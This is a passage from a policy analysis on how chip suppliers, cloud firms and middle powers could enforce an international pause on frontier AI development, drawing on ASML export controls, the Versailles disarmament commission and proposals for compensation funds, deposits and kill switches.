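Acting against China is becoming cheaper for the Netherlands. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 36% to 19% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Demand elsewhere is strong enough that ASML (2026) expects total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026.

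Acting against the United States would be much harder. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks in which Washington got the Netherlands to restrict sales of older lithography machines to China. None of the American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. ASML makes its most advanced machines under an American licence and gets their light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could respond by stopping production of those machines.

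Dylan concludes that a supplier has leverage only if the other side can't easily replace the product, would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and couldn't make the supplier give in by escalating. Nobody can replace ASML's machines, but the Netherlands would probably fail the other two tests in a dispute with Washington. Taiwan would fail them more clearly, because it needs American weapons to deter an invasion.

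China has retaliated economically against both South Korea and Japan. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours to the country, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half the next year. South Korea kept the system but said it had no plans to accept more. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a military response. China told its citizens to avoid travelling to Japan and halted seafood imports. Both countries could survive losses on this scale, so they might well join a cut-off of China if the United States led it.

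For the United Arab Emirates, the revenue lost in a shutdown would be a much smaller obstacle than the risk of losing American chips and protection. If the roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents in Stargate UAE's first phase rented for $2 an hour each, shutting them down for a year would cost about $2.5 billion, or less than half a percent of the country's GDP.

A large cloud company may have a direct interest in the violator. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would be very unlikely to cut off OpenAI on its own, but it would probably obey a US government order. The temporary ban on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, according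 to Brookings. Cloud companies are therefore nearly useless for stopping a domestic developer unless its government wants it stopped.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Even enforcers that want to stop a breakout may hope that another will pay for it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of n suppliers could stop a breakout alone, that stopping it is worth 2 to each of them, and that acting costs 1. If all of them act with the same probability, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when there is a 50% chance that none of the others will act. The chance that nobody acts is then

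(1/2)^(n/(n − 1))

In the extended version of Gan's model, r is the probability that a penalty follows a timely finding. It falls from 75% with two suppliers to 58% with five because more countries are able to impose the penalty.

Some penalties work only if every supplier takes part. If each of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory is 80% likely to refuse a violator, and they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is only 51%. The last one still selling could also charge the violator almost any price. An agreement should therefore name who acts first and require competing suppliers to stop on the same day.

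### Siding with an ally

An enforcer may also believe its ally too readily, or demand more proof against it than against a rival. The US government has made neutrality harder. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they can't belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The American initiative, Pax Silica, is a supply-chain group that began in December 2025 with eleven member states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Its members include Japan and South Korea.

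Some countries are trying to stay on good terms with both the US and China. Kazakhstan joined the American group and a Chinese-led one within about three weeks in mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence this way, because great powers that can't verify each other's AI need someone both will trust. But these countries keep that trust by delaying commitments and aligning selectively. That approach would suit an inspector better than a guarantor, who has to penalise one side within weeks.

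Outsiders who favor one side can weaken a pause even if they never punish anyone. In Gan's main example, the leader's share of strategic control is 50%, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If support from chip suppliers raised that share to 55%, the follower would have more to gain from a breakout, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60%, it would end at month 2.9.

### Losing interest: Germany after 1918

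After the First World War, the Allies limited the German army to 100,000 men and created a commission to monitor its disarmament (German History in Documents and Images, *The Versailles Treaty*). The commission, which Germany paid for, could demand any document it considered necessary and supervised the destruction of surplus weapons.

The Allies disagreed from the beginning about the supervision of German disarmament, according to UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad*, but at first they could still act together. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany accepted their terms on disarmament and reparations. Germany accepted within a week.

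By the middle of the decade, Britain in particular cared more about reconciliation with Germany than about pursuing every remaining violation. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army was secretly working with the Soviet Union. The Allies agreed on 12 December to withdraw the inspectors, and on 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former German head of government, confirmed the secret work in parliament. The inspectors still left on 31 January 1927, the date given in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*.

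Marshal Ferdinand Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. According to TIME's *Momentous Transition*, written at the time, this was untrue and the Allies had settled for enough disarmament to keep France safe. The League of Nations inherited a right to investigate Germany but never used it. When Germany openly reintroduced conscription in March 1935, Britain, France and Italy only protested. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build more warships than the peace treaty allowed.

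Shuster, in *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006), concludes that disarmament worked at first and then failed as the Allies' ideas about the post-war world diverged. The Allies relaxed enforcement even though they knew about many breaches, because they decided that none was worth a confrontation. Enforcers of an AI pause could likewise overlook a series of training runs slightly over the limit until overlooking them became normal.

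A clean record could also make enforcers careless. Suppose an enforcer estimates the yearly chance of a breach using Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. Its estimate falls from 33% after one year to 8% after ten. If chip stocks have grown over that time, the enforcer has become less worried about a breakout even though one is now easier.

### Using the penalty for something else

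In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr to collect overdue reparations from Germany. Germany then obstructed the arms inspectors, who couldn't begin a new general inspection until September 1924, and all the Allies lost information about German weapons.

A government that can cut off a country's chips or AI models will be tempted to use that power to demand other things. Washington already demands a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, and it has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, according to ECFR's *Capability club*. If enforcers of a pause did this, a country that complied could still be penalized over a tariff dispute, and a violator might escape penalties by buying more of the enforcer's exports. Countries would then have less reason to comply.

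### Acting together

Suppliers that act together are harder to single out for punishment. After the American cut-off of June 2026, the investor Judith Dada suggested combining Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, argues that each would be fragile alone but that together they might better withstand American escalation. Dada wanted to secure access to American models, but a similar group could enforce a pause.

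Such a group would have to hold out only until the breakout stopped or became pointless, which takes less than a year in Gan's model. It could probably do so against China with American support. It could hold out against the United States only as long as its most exposed member did. Washington could threaten to stop arms deliveries to Taiwan the next day, and Dutch or Canadian promises of solidarity would not replace those weapons.

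A government that wants others to join a cut-off can encourage them by taking losses first. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before asking the Dutch to restrict ASML, and an American official described this as having "skin in the game". Dylan doubts this was much of a concession, since Washington wanted those controls anyway.

### Compensation and deposits

A compensation fund would offset an enforcer's losses from forgone sales. Replacing all of ASML's Chinese revenue for a year would take about €10.8 billion. At a 5% chance of payout each year, the expected cost would be about €540 million a year, which a group of rich countries could easily afford.

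The actual loss would probably be smaller. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion lithography machines by 30% in 2027, from about 130 a year, so it evidently expects buyers for more machines than it can make now. But a pause might reduce that demand, and IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales in China are at risk from the proposed American ban. A fund with payments fixed in advance would avoid an argument during a crisis about the actual loss.

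Compensation would make enforcers more likely to act against China, but not much more likely to act against the United States, because money can't replace everything they might lose by doing so. No fund could replace ASML's US-made light source within a year, or defend Taiwan if the United States withdrew its support.

The parties could also leave deposits with an outside enforcer, which they would forfeit if they broke the pause. The enforcer would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to find a way to hurt the violator. The closest precedent is the roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves that Western countries froze in 2022. That was about 15% of Russia's yearly GDP, and Russia kept fighting. A deposit worth the same share of American GDP would exceed $4 trillion.

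The Russian case also shows that whoever holds the money may be afraid to use it. Most of the reserves were in Belgium, which resisted a plan to use them for a loan to Ukraine because it feared lawsuits and retaliation. In December 2025 EU leaders decided to fund the loan by borrowing instead. A deposit for an AI pause would need several holders and an agreed rule for transferring it. If forfeited, it should go to a fund for AI safety or poor countries, because a holder that could keep it would profit from finding a breach.

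### Penalties fixed in law

A law that requires a penalty gives the enforcer an excuse for imposing it. In October 2023 the United States extended its own export rules to some Dutch machines. Dylan notes that this could shield the Dutch government from Chinese retaliation, because the Dutch could say that the United States had left them no choice. A Dutch law that took effect automatically when inspectors reported a violation might offer similar protection, though China could reply that the Dutch had written the law themselves.

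The law would also have to take effect immediately. The Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of ASML's machines, but it let the company keep shipping some of them until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. A similar delay during a breakout would let the violator buy everything it needed before the law took effect.

Writing a penalty into law also helps against fatigue, because a government that wants to drop the penalty has to repeal it rather than neglect it. But a law can permit action without requiring it. The League of Nations, for example, had a legal right to investigate Germany but no duty to do so. An AI law would need to require action, and ideally let a court enforce that duty if ministers delayed.

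### Making both powers vulnerable

Compensation, joint action and automatic laws would all work better against China than against the United States. Beijing might therefore insist that outsiders be able to hurt either country about equally if it broke the pause.

The United States and China could both keep chips in neutral countries that could switch them off. Equal percentages wouldn't be enough, because if each country kept 10% of its chips abroad, it could still use the 90% at home to break the agreement. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so it would have to put 86% of its chips abroad to have no more at home than China has in total, which no American government is likely to accept.

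Shared licence keys would be more practical, because the chips could stay where they are, but nobody has built such a system. Until someone does, the best available approach may be to choose penalties that are similar in effect, even if they differ in form. For instance, China could lose chip imports, and American AI companies could lose access to foreign markets. The two penalties would need enforcers with different dependencies, and the states most willing to penalise the United States have little that it needs.

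### Trading chips for access instead

Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China only if they get continued access to frontier AI in return. Without that access, Forethought argues, an American lead in superintelligence could leave them economically and militarily powerless.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, expressed a similar worry in an interview published by 80,000 Hours. He expects most countries to get the risks of AI and few of the benefits. According to Reed, who interviewed him, Leicht favours joining the American supply chain, controlling its bottlenecks and trading computing power for access. If that failed, allies could build their own frontier model for roughly $500 billion over four years.

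Losing access is a real danger. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note that the American cut-off of June 2026 came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. They expect supply-chain positions to be most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheaper ones.

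Forethought's bargain depends on retaliation. If the United States withdrew access, its allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they would demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States broke its promise after developing superintelligence.

This bargain would commit the allies' chips to one side, and it would weaken a pause in two other ways. Forethought suggests that the allies invest billions or even trillions in leading AI companies, which would give them a financial reason to want the race to continue. And if they carried out their threat to supply China, its chip stock would grow faster, leaving less time to respond to a Chinese breakout.

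Allies could also use the retaliation clause against the United States for showing restraint. A pause might require the United States to withhold a dangerous new model from everyone, including its allies. Unless the bargain made an exception, the allies could treat this as a broken promise and start selling to China. The same problem would arise if Washington suspended a model because of a real security risk.

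But parts of the bargain could support a pause. Kill switches would give outsiders power over American data centres, which most other proposals would not, and Forethought wants allies to demand a pause if the United States seems close to total dominance. Forethought concedes that the US government may refuse, since pausing has serious drawbacks if the risk of losing control of AI is low. The demand would also come so late that the United States might already be too powerful for the allies to resist.

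Middle powers could instead ask for access to AI models in exchange for enforcing a pause. The United States would share models that inspectors had approved, and its allies would keep supplying permitted chips until inspectors reported a breach. The United States would give up little, because the models would no longer be improving quickly. China would have to make a similar offer, or the enforcers would again depend on one side.

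Which strategy is better depends mainly on whether a pause is achievable. If no pause is achievable, a country that refused to bargain for access might end up with neither safety nor influence. But if one is, trading the supply chain's leverage to one competitor would give up much of what could sustain the pause.

### Who may end the pause

Enforcers need to know when a pause is over, because until then they may have to treat new development as a breach. Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. These agreements deal mainly with how one country may leave.

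Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events such as a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

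A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. If the pause instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, one government could prolong it forever. Finke suggests that, if unanimity seemed too unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide. Choosing that group would be difficult because the United States and China would each want to be in it and to keep the other's allies out.

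Outsiders could disagree about whether an early withdrawal is lawful. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of breaking it. If a country left an AI pause with a similar explanation, one supplier might consider the exit lawful and keep selling it chips, while another might consider it a breach and stop. The technical body should therefore rule on the country's explanation, and restrictions on chips should remain in place until the notice period ends.

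The enforcers shouldn't decide when the pause ends, because many would have a financial stake in the decision. TSMC and ASML could expect large orders when development resumed, so Taiwan and the Netherlands might accept weak evidence that AI had become safe. A neutral country paid to guard licence keys or host monitored data centres would lose that income, so it might look for reasons to prolong the pause. Finke warns that interested actors could manipulate the conditions for ending it. For example, if the pause could end only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause an accident.

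An agreement could reduce this problem by paying hosts a fixed sum for the whole term, even if the pause ended early. Hosts would still gain from an extension, though, and no payment is likely to match what chip suppliers would earn from a new race. Excluding both hosts and suppliers from the vote would be safer. That would leave the decision to the parties and to countries with no financial stake. But the United States and China would have little reason to accept the votes of countries that had nothing to withhold from them.
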